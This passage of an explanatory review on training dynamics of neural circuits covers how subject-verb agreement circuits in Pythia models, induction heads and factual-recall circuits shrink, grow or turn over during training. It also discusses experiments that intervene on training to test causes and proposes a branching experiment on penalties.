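| pythia-1b | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| pythia-410m, seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| pythia-410m, seed 5 | 477 | 319 | 311 | 178 | 58 | 29 |
| pythia-410m, seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| pythia-410m, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| pythia-410m, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

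In all eleven runs, the number of neurons in the circuit fell from each checkpoint to the next up to step 18,000. After that, the runs diverged. In pythia-1b, the number nearly doubled by step 50,000 before falling again. Five runs ended with more neurons in the circuit than at step 18,000. The claim that the circuit shrinks during training therefore fits the first eighth of training much better than the rest.

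Most of the neurons that survived the early decline stayed in the set as it grew again. In pythia-1b, all 21 neurons at step 18,000 had been among the 42 at step 8,000. Twenty of them were still among the 41 at step 50,000, and 18 were among the final 31.

In seeds 3 and 4, by contrast, training loss spiked late in the run, and the neuron counts jumped at the same points, around step 83,000 for seed 3 and step 123,000 for seed 4. Seed 3 could still do the task after its spike, and its count soon fell again, but none of the 12 neurons in its set at step 50,000 were among the final 30. Seed 4 lost much of its ability and had to relearn agreement. It ended with 255 neurons, only one of which had been among the 35 at step 50,000.

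The researchers see these two runs as a sign of a general pressure towards smaller circuits once a model has learned agreement. Seed 3 supports this, because its circuit shrank a second time. Seed 4's circuit was large when relearning started, but only about 20,000 training steps remained after the spike, too few to show whether it would have shrunk. Because a loss spike disturbs the whole network at once, neither run shows where such a pressure would come from.

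### From one attention head to another

The neurons at the subject's position can affect the verb only if an attention head carries their signal to the end of the sentence. In pythia-1b, the main head doing this changed during training. The table gives the lower of each head's necessity and sufficiency scores. L15 H7 is head 7 in layer 15, counting both from zero.

| Head | Step 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
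|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L15 H7 | 51% | 43% | 25% | 9% | 4% |
| L15 H2 | 24% | 18% | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| L13 H7 | 12% | 22% | 41% | 55% | 67% |

L13 H7 took over gradually, and both it and L15 H7 carried part of the signal for a long stretch of training. The model passed nearly all the test pairs before, during and after the change.

The researchers also checked whether the neurons changed along with the heads. They replaced a neuron's value with its value from the paired sentence and measured how far the model's verb preference moved. They repeated the swap while blocking the new value's effect through one of the heads. If the preference moves by 10 points in the first test and 4 in the second, the other 6 points must have passed through that head. Early in training, most of the important neurons worked through L15 H7. Later, many worked through both L15 H7 and L13 H7, and by the end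 most worked through L13 H7.

After step 18,000, the same neurons in pythia-1b came to depend on a different head, a change that comparing connections would show but comparing neurons alone would miss.

The smaller runs varied more. In all ten, the set of three most important heads changed between step 2,000 and step 143,000. The single most important head changed in six runs. The new one was in an earlier layer in three of those six, a later layer in two and the same layer in one, so the move to an earlier layer in pythia-1b is not a general rule.

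### Eighteen neurons and one head

The researchers also built a small circuit by hand for the fully trained pythia-1b. They began with attention head L13 H7 and 21 promising neurons, then removed three neurons that made little difference. Ten of the remaining 18 neurons are at the subject's position, in layers 1 to 12, and respond strongly to plural nouns but hardly at all to singular nouns or other words. The other eight are at the end of the sentence, in layers 14 and 15. Three of them support the correct verb and five work against it.

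The researchers measured the circuit's effect with the agreement gap, the average logarithm of how many times likelier the correct verb is than the wrong one. The full model has a gap of 3.48, which makes the correct verb typically about 32 times as likely. With averages in place of the circuit's values, the gap falls to 0.76. With values from the paired sentence, it falls to −2.29, while running the paired sentence itself gives −3.48. This leads to the following scores:

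necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

Most of the effect comes from the head L13 H7, which alone scores 67 per cent for necessity and 68 per cent for sufficiency. Changing the 18 neurons as well raises the scores to 78 and 83 per cent. Changing the head together with every neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, raises them only to 83 and 88 per cent. Within the head, a single direction in a 256-dimensional space carries essentially the whole signal.

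The circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia, with a sufficiency of 82 per cent, and on nouns and verbs that the researchers hadn't used to find it. Sufficiency fell to 42 per cent when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". This may be because the eight neurons at the end of the sentence work properly only after a noun.

These 19 components aren't the whole mechanism, since L15 H2 and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. The researchers also left out the first block of neurons, because ablating it at the subject's position badly damaged the model's predictions. They suggest that this block determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and that their circuit carries the result to the verb. The count of 18 neurons doesn't continue the decline from 555 to 31, because *k*₅₀ counts only neurons at the subject's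 position and leaves out the head.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. If a text contains "Ms Okafor" and later "Ms", the head attends from the second "Ms" to "Okafor" and makes the model more likely to repeat the surname. Because this works for any pair of tokens, researchers can test for it with random text.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* traces these heads in three models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE is a mixture of experts that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The paper tests every head on 2,000 random sequences, each with a pair of tokens A and B followed later by another A. A head passes if its attention from the second A to B is at least 50 times its average attention to other positions. For example, with 250 other positions, a head would have to give B about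 a sixth of its attention.

To see what ratios arise by chance, the researcher repeated the measurement on five Pythia checkpoints with a random position in place of B. The 99th percentile of these ratios was between 1.4 and 2.1 at all five, so a ratio of 50 is far above the usual noise. But the size of the circuit depends strongly on the cutoff. In the later Pythia checkpoints, between 33 and 43 heads exceeded the noise level, while the circuits defined by the cutoff of 50 had about three to six heads in each of the three models.

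By that cutoff, the models had about two-thirds of their final induction heads within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training, although their first circuits had a Jaccard overlap with the final ones of only about a third:

| Model | Tokens needed for about two-thirds of the final heads | Share of training | Overlap of first and final circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion | 2% | 0.33 |
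| OLMo 1B | 10 billion | 0.3% | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 41 billion | 0.8% | 0.29 |

These figures are based on very few heads. OLMo's final circuit has three heads, and none of its early heads dropped out, so an overlap of 0.33 means that it started with one head and gained two. If it had started with two of the three, the overlap would have been 0.67. In Pythia and OLMoE, however, strong heads dropped out. The two strongest induction heads at OLMoE's first checkpoint had ratios of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end.

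The study covers only about ten checkpoints per model, so it can date changes only to within the gap between checkpoints. In Pythia, no head passes at step 512, and several pass at step 3,000 (about 6 billion tokens), the next checkpoint in the main series. But the noise measurements include step 1,000, where at least one head already had a ratio of 125. Induction heads therefore appeared in Pythia by about 2 billion tokens, in line with what Tigges and colleagues found. The circuit described as Pythia's first is the one present at step 3,000, and some heads may have appeared or disappeared before then. OLMoE's first public checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, so its earliest circuit is unknown.

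### Heads that fail the screen but still matter

A head can stop attending to B and still help the model continue the sequence. The researcher therefore zeroed the outputs of the heads that had dropped out and measured how often the model still predicted B. In Pythia, this lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points at the early checkpoint but did no harm at the end of training, which confirmed that the heads had left the circuit. They had become attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text.

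In OLMoE, zeroing the dropped heads still lowered accuracy by 4.0 points at the end. Zeroing just one of them, whose ratio had fallen from 156 to 1, lowered it by 3.1 points. This is a large effect, because the full model was right only about 4 to 5 per cent of the time on these random sequences. The head now attended from the second A back to the first, which helps the model find the earlier pair. Another head had attended this way at every checkpoint without ever passing the induction screen. Zeroing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

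The screen therefore misses some heads needed for induction, and overlap in OLMoE is low partly because some heads changed roles within the circuit. The study covers only one training run per model, so it can't show how often dropped heads keep such a role.

By contrast, none of the attention sinks dropped out at a later checkpoint. Their number grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia and from 11 to 202 in OLMo.

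### Factual recall and semantic roles

Circuits don't shrink in every study. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined how OLMo-7B completes sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of", using 160 facts, 40 intermediate checkpoints and the finished model. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024.

This is consistent with the findings on agreement, because the two studies count different things. Hakimi and colleagues worked backwards from each predicted token and kept every component whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They did not look for the smallest set that could do the task, and they counted a head as active even if it helped with only one fact. The model was also still learning. It got 80 per cent of the facts about places right by 104 billion tokens of training, but reached that level for facts about people only at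 293 billion.

The more specialised heads changed most. From one checkpoint to the next, heads that contributed broadly kept that role 95 per cent of the time, while heads specific to single answers kept theirs only 48 per cent. At the last intermediate checkpoint, the answer-specific heads had an overlap of 0.2 with those in the finished model. However, that checkpoint came at 838 billion tokens out of 2.7 trillion, so more than two-thirds of training was still to come.

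Hakimi and colleagues also found that blocks of neurons had more stable roles than heads. They caution that this may be because blocks are larger. A block contains so many neurons that some of them are likely to contribute to almost any prediction, even if which ones contribute changes over time.

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, studied how Pythia-1B tracks the role each thing plays in an event. For example, "The courier delivered the package to the" should end with a destination, such as "office", while "The courier delivered the package with the" should end with an instrument, such as "truck". At each checkpoint, they selected the 200 connections with the highest EAP-IG scores.

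These connections joined between 29 and 54 components at the start, depending on the role, and between 31 and 36 at the end. Aljaafari and colleagues describe this as gradual contraction, but the smallest circuit must have grown, since it started with 29 components and every final circuit had at least 31. The number of connections stayed at 200 because the researchers had fixed it.

They also conclude that the circuits developed gradually. Their evidence is that statistical estimates of when a sharp transition occurred have very wide ranges, in one case from step 128 to step 114,000. Such a range is consistent with gradual change, but the data could also be too noisy to locate a sudden one. For another role, the best estimate is step 50,000, which falls outside the stated range of 128 to 10,000.

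The circuits' measured performance varied much more than their structure. For sentences about who benefits from an action, performance rose sharply around step 50,000, dropped and then partly recovered. A fixed number of top-scoring connections may capture most of the mechanism at one checkpoint and much less at another, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean the model stopped using the circuit.

### Constant turnover in a model of computer code

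Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, tracked which neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B responded to 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for", as the model trained on 2 trillion tokens. For each element, he selected the 5 per cent of neurons that responded most strongly, or 7,373 neurons. As a baseline for noise, he compared the neurons selected with two sets of prompts at the same checkpoint. These groups overlapped by 84 per cent, so the choice of prompts alone could make about 16 per cent of the selected neurons appear to change between checkpoints.

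For 16 of the elements, the grammar limits what can come next, so Wilam could measure how well the model predicted the next element. These predictions stopped improving within the first 4 per cent of training, but the neurons in each group kept changing until the end. Even late in training, about 46 per cent of a group's neurons were replaced over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, well above the 16 per cent expected from noise.

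The model also came to depend more on whichever neurons were in the group at the time. Removing them raised the loss by 0.06 more than removing random neurons at the first checkpoint, by 0.25 more at 84 billion tokens and by 0.40 more at the end. By then, removing the neurons that had been in the group at 84 billion tokens had no clear effect beyond that of removing random neurons. But 57 per cent of departures from the group were followed by a return at a later checkpoint, compared with 17 per cent for similar neurons outside the group.

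This looks very different from the stable core of agreement neurons in pythia-1b, but the methods differ too. Wilam chose thousands of neurons by how strongly they respond, while the agreement study chose a few dozen by their estimated effect on the verb. Turnover continued even among the top 1 per cent in OpenCoder, but that group still contains about 1,475 neurons, so a stable core of 20 could easily go unnoticed.

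### How this compares with the small networks

Like the shortest-path circuit, the agreement circuit shrank after the network could already do the task. In pythia-1b, the change in neurons looks like refinement, because most of the later neurons were already in the earlier, larger set. The switch from L15 H7 to L13 H7 looks more like replacement, so a single circuit can change in both ways at once.

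The cause must be at least partly different, because the Pythia models had no L1 penalty. Weight decay is a possible cause, but duplicating a neuron doesn't generally increase the weight decay penalty. The researchers who studied agreement suggest that the early circuit forms by chance from useful features, then serves as a scaffold for a smaller and more specialised one. They haven't tested this, and they leave the cause of the change to future work. They note a parallel with grokking, but their models already did well on sentences that weren't used to find the circuit before the circuit shrank, whereas in grokking that success comes late.

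*k*₅₀ can also fall even if every neuron keeps contributing. Suppose 100 neurons each supply 1 per cent of an effect and their contributions add up, so it takes 50 of them to reach half. If ten neurons later supply 5 per cent each and the other 90 share the rest, *k*₅₀ falls to 10, although all 100 still contribute. In the shortest-path network, by contrast, the final ten connections did the task alone.

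A set of neurons can also meet the 50 per cent standard and still fall far short of reproducing the task. In the fully trained pythia-1b, a set that is exactly 50 per cent sufficient moves the agreement gap from 3.48 to zero, leaving the model with no preference, on average, between the two verbs. Ablating a set that is exactly 50 per cent necessary lowers the gap to 1.74, so the correct verb is still typically almost six times as likely as the wrong one.

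## Changing the training run to test what causes the order

The researchers who counted agreement neurons in pythia-1b suggest that the large early circuit serves as a scaffold for the smaller one that follows. The large circuit appeared first in their checkpoints, but that could have happened even if the small one didn't need it. Testing whether the small circuit depends on the large one requires changing the training run.

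### The same order with and without dependence

Suppose a network has two weights, *a* and *b*, that start at zero, serve separate tasks, and should each reach 1. Examples of *a*'s task are ten times as common. Each weight's distance from 1 shrinks at a rate proportional to how common its examples are, so *a* reaches 0.9 in a tenth of the time *b* takes. In another network, the output is the product *a*·*b*, which should equal 1, and training starts from *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1. Again, *a* reaches 0.9 first.

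If we hold *a* at zero throughout training, *b* still reaches 0.9 on schedule in the first network but never moves in the second, because there changing *b* has no effect on the output while *a* is zero. Checkpoints from the two ordinary runs would show the same order, although *b* depends on *a* only in the second network.

The earlier component could also be a by-product that the later one never uses, or a competitor that delays it. Ablating it in the finished network doesn't show whether the later one needed it to form. Other parts may have adapted to its presence, so that removing it does damage even if the network could have learned the task without it. The network may also have needed the component during training but not afterwards.

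Three kinds of change to the training run give more direct evidence:

| Change | If the suspected cause matters | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Block A during training | B forms late, badly or not at all | B forms as usual |
| Supply A from the start | B forms sooner | B's timing barely changes |
| Switch a penalty on or off partway | The change in the circuit starts or stops | The circuit changes as before |

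Each of these can affect more than its target, so the details of the intervention matter.

### Blocking syntactic attention

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, blocked one component in BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. During ordinary training, some of BERT's attention heads abruptly come to focus on grammatical partners, such as a verb and its object. Soon after this syntactic attention appears, the model gets much better at BLiMP, a grammar test in which it should prefer, for example, "These patients do respect themselves" to the same sentence with "himself". Both changes happen during a steep fall in the loss, around steps 20,000 to 30,000.

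Across 25 BERT models trained from different seeds, those with more syntactic attention had neither better grammar nor lower loss. This is weak evidence that grammar and loss don't depend on syntactic attention, because all 25 models had a similar amount of it.

Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · (total attention between grammatical partners)

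For each pair of partners, the term counts the strongest attention any head gives. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds at step 100,000. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks that the researchers used to train the models further.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE score | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 74% |
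| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Suppressed until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 75% |

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability to develop is too strong for these figures. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the grammar test, so the suppressed models kept about 70 per cent of the usual gain over chance, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these abilities. The penalty also stayed on until the end of training. A model that can barely attend from a verb to its subject will have trouble making them agree, even if it didn't need that attention to learn agreement. The experiment shows that suppressing syntactic attention lowers grammar scores, but not whether it disrupts learning the grammar or using it.

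Promoting syntactic attention had not improved the model's grammar by step 100,000, and it made the loss much worse. Chen and colleagues attribute this to competition between strategies. When they suppressed syntactic attention, the loss began to fall suddenly at about step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training, which suggests that the model had turned to another strategy that syntactic attention normally crowds out.

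If so, a short delay to syntactic attention might help. Suppressing it until step 3,000 lowered the final loss from 1.77 to 1.75, and once the suppression ended, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly. But the gain was small, neither grammar nor GLUE scores improved significantly, and the researchers had picked step 3,000 because it gave the lowest loss. The advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

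The timing of the penalty's release mattered more. Models did worst on every measure when the penalty ended during the sudden fall near step 6,000. When it ended later, the usual jump in syntactic attention did not happen, but the damage was limited. Anyone who switches a penalty partway through a run should therefore try several switching points, because a badly timed switch can itself do harm.

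### Supplying parts of an induction head

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, took the opposite approach and supplied parts of the circuit already finished. They trained small transformers with two layers of eight attention heads each. Each sequence shows two images, each followed by its label, then repeats one of the images, and the network has to give that image's label. The labels change at random between sequences, so the network must look back in the sequence for the answer. Accuracy stays at about 50 per cent for a while, then rises quickly to almost 100 per cent as induction heads form.

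The solution has three parts. A first-layer head copies information about each image to the position of its label. A second-layer head matches the repeated image to that copy and then copies the label to the output. To study these parts separately, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, in which they overwrote some activations with ideal values at every training step while the rest of the network learned.

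| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three parts | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| First-layer copying | Matching and label copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 |
| Label copying | First-layer copying and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
| First-layer copying and matching | Label copying | Smooth from the start |
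| First-layer copying and label copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |

A product of three numbers behaves in much the same way. Let the output be *a*·*b*·*c*, with a target of 1 and all three numbers starting at 0.1. Gradient descent changes *a* in proportion to (1 − *abc*)·*bc*, which is about 0.01 at the start. Fixing *b* and *c* at 1 raises this to 0.9, so *a* initially grows about 90 times as fast. When all three are trained, each has little effect until the others are larger, so they grow slowly at first and then speed up together. No single one of them triggers the drop in loss.

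Experiments that changed the training data supported this account. Adding more kinds of image slowed the learning of matching but not of label copying, while adding more labels slowed label copying but not matching. Either change delayed the complete induction head.

Singh and colleagues also tried inserting perfect attention into each checkpoint of an ordinary run, which takes less compute than retraining. In that test, label copying seemed to form suddenly, although it forms smoothly when the network has perfect attention throughout training. Poor matching had already delayed label copying in the ordinary run, and a repair made at a checkpoint can't undo that delay. An ablation at a checkpoint is a causal test of what the network computes at that moment, but it gives only correlational evidence about what drives learning.

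When Singh and colleagues supplied the first layer by fixing its weights at their final values from an earlier run, the second layer learned much faster if that run had started from the same random weights as the new one. First layers from other seeds did the same job, but their outputs were in a form that the second layer was not set up to use. The researchers therefore clamped activations instead of weights.

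### Redundant heads speed up learning

Several second-layer heads became induction heads, even though the researchers used no dropout. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. The model reached 98 per cent accuracy with only the strongest of these heads, and also with only the others.

To test whether the network needed the extra heads to learn the task, Singh and colleagues retrained it eight times, each time with a different second-layer head as the only active one in that layer. Every version learned the task almost perfectly but later than the full network did, so the extra heads were not necessary, though they made learning faster.

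The order in which heads appeared also depended on which other heads were present. The second head to emerge in the full network was the third slowest when trained alone. From the checkpoints alone, it might have seemed to be a naturally fast learner. These comparisons all start from one set of random weights, so the ranking of particular heads is weak evidence about other runs.

### Recent experiments with penalties and learning rules

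No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have changed an L1 penalty, weight decay, dropout or width partway through a run and then extracted sufficient circuits from each branch. The closest experiment is by Sager and colleagues, who copied a network at epoch 20,000, after it had grokked modular addition. One copy kept the standard training rule, and the other switched to their own rule, which gives every neuron a learning signal of equal size.

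The first copy stayed at about 154 effective neurons out of 256. The second passed 240 within 300 epochs, while its test accuracy stayed above 98 per cent. The effective neuron count only measures how evenly the output weights are spread, so the researchers also removed neurons one at a time and measured how evenly the effects were spread. By that measure, the number rose from about 102 to 184. Changing the training rule can therefore undo the concentration even after the network has learned the task.

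Other runs confirmed the role of weight decay. When Sager and colleagues left the gradients alone and scaled each neuron's weight decay to the size of its learning signal, the network used about 254 effective neurons. When they equalised the gradients but kept each neuron's original ratio of learning signal to decay, it used about 147. In networks with 2,048 neurons in the layer, they pruned as many neurons as they could while keeping 95 per cent test accuracy. Between 33 and 98 neurons remained under the standard rule, compared with 138 to 229 with equalised gradients. The number remaining is close to a measure of circuit size, but it covers neurons in one layer, not connections through the whole network.

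Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, changed weight decay itself. A small transformer had grokked the task of tracking how deeply parentheses are nested, and Xu continued training from one checkpoint with four different coefficients:

| Weight decay | Test accuracy | Depth readable by a linear formula (R²) | Length of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | 0.99 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 97.2% | 0.90 | 17.7 |
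| 1 (unchanged) | 98.2% | 0.85 | 15.3 |
| 2 | 98.5% | 0.71 | 14.3 |

The network kept its solution without weight decay, but it encoded depth differently. A small neural network could still predict the depth from the activations almost perfectly in all four branches. Xu did not measure circuit size, so the experiment can't show whether weight decay removed neurons or only rearranged the information they carried.

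Varying the strength of a penalty can also show whether it sets the timing of a change. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) varies weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and tracks a few activations that grow far larger than the rest and later decline. They peak earlier when weight decay is stronger, and the peak time has a correlation of −0.985 with the logarithm of the weight decay coefficient. Such a regular pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence, though these activations are not circuits.

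Researchers can also train a network specifically to shrink its circuits. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) started from finished language models, repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring connections and trained a small set of added weights to restore the original outputs. Across four tasks and eight models, the resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those that EAP-IG found in the unchanged models, though some were larger. For agreement in GPT-2, for example, the procedure left 453 connections, while EAP-IG needed only 240. A better search could also have produced smaller circuits, so Senthil Kumar repeated the procedure without training any weights. The circuits were then larger in 29 of the 32 combinations of task and model, which shows that changes to the network accounted for most of the reduction. Because the procedure prunes deliberately, it doesn't show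 that ordinary training would shrink the same circuits.

Most other studies vary a constraint between runs rather than within one. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains the same transformer design at five levels of weight sparsity, with three seeds each, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* varies dropout and width. These comparisons show how a constraint affects the finished network, but not when during training it has that effect.

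### Branching the shortest-path run

The shortest-path network would suit a branching experiment. At epoch 1,000 it already works on new graphs, but its circuit still has 73 connections, which later shrink to ten. According to He and colleagues, the L1 penalty causes this shrinkage. To test this, one could copy the network at that epoch, together with the running averages that AdamW keeps for each weight, and continue training in three branches. The first would keep both the L1 penalty and weight decay, the second would have neither, and the third would have only weight decay. Every update uses all the training graphs, so there is no random order of examples to match, and the branches would differ only in their penalties.

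| Suspected cause of the shrinkage | Both penalties | No penalty | Weight decay only |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Shrinks to about 10 | Stays near 73 | Stays near 73 |
| Weight decay | Shrinks to about 10 | Stays near 73 | Shrinks |
| Further training on the task | Shrinks to about 10 | Shrinks | Shrinks |

If L1 only speeds up a change that further training would make anyway, the circuit should shrink in all three branches, but fastest in the first. The first row is the most likely result given the size of the weight updates, but nobody has run the test.

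At each checkpoint, researchers should find the smallest circuit in each branch that meets the same absolute error limit. They should also report the full network's error with the circuit's size, because a branch without L1 may become less accurate, and a circuit that misses the limit for that reason isn't comparable. The branches start from the same neurons, so researchers can also compare their circuits connection by connection.

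Five seeds would match the number of runs He and colleagues report. If L1 made no difference, the circuit would be smaller with L1 in all five pairs only about 3 per cent of the time. The runs should need little compute, since the original experiments ran on a laptop's graphics chip. Other seeds may reach good performance earlier or later, so it would be better to branch each run when its test loss first falls below a fixed level, rather than always at epoch 1,000.

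The weight-decay branch also needs a stronger version. At the original coefficient of 0.01, decay alone would shrink a weight by only about 17 per cent over the remaining 19,000 epochs, so a circuit that stayed large would show little about weight decay in general. A coefficient of 1, which Nanda and colleagues used for modular addition, would be a fairer test. Decay this strong might make neurons align instead of disappear, as it did in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, so the test should include a second count of connections after aligned neurons are merged.

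Switching L1 back on at epoch 5,000 in the branch without penalties would further test whether L1 causes the circuit to shrink. If it does, the circuit should stay large until then and start to shrink soon afterwards. If the circuit shrinks at the usual time, L1 is not the cause.

None of these branches would show whether the network needed the large circuit to reach the small one. To test this, one could return to the original starting weights, hold everything except the ten final connections at zero, and train again. If the ten learned the task, the other connections were not necessary, although they may have made learning faster, as the extra heads did in Singh and colleagues' work. If the ten failed, one possible reason is that a neuron whose only input weight starts out negative outputs zero for every distance, so it receives no gradient and can't recover. In the full network, other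 connections could have kept that neuron active until its weight changed sign. Those connections would then have been a scaffold, needed to form the small circuit but not part of it.
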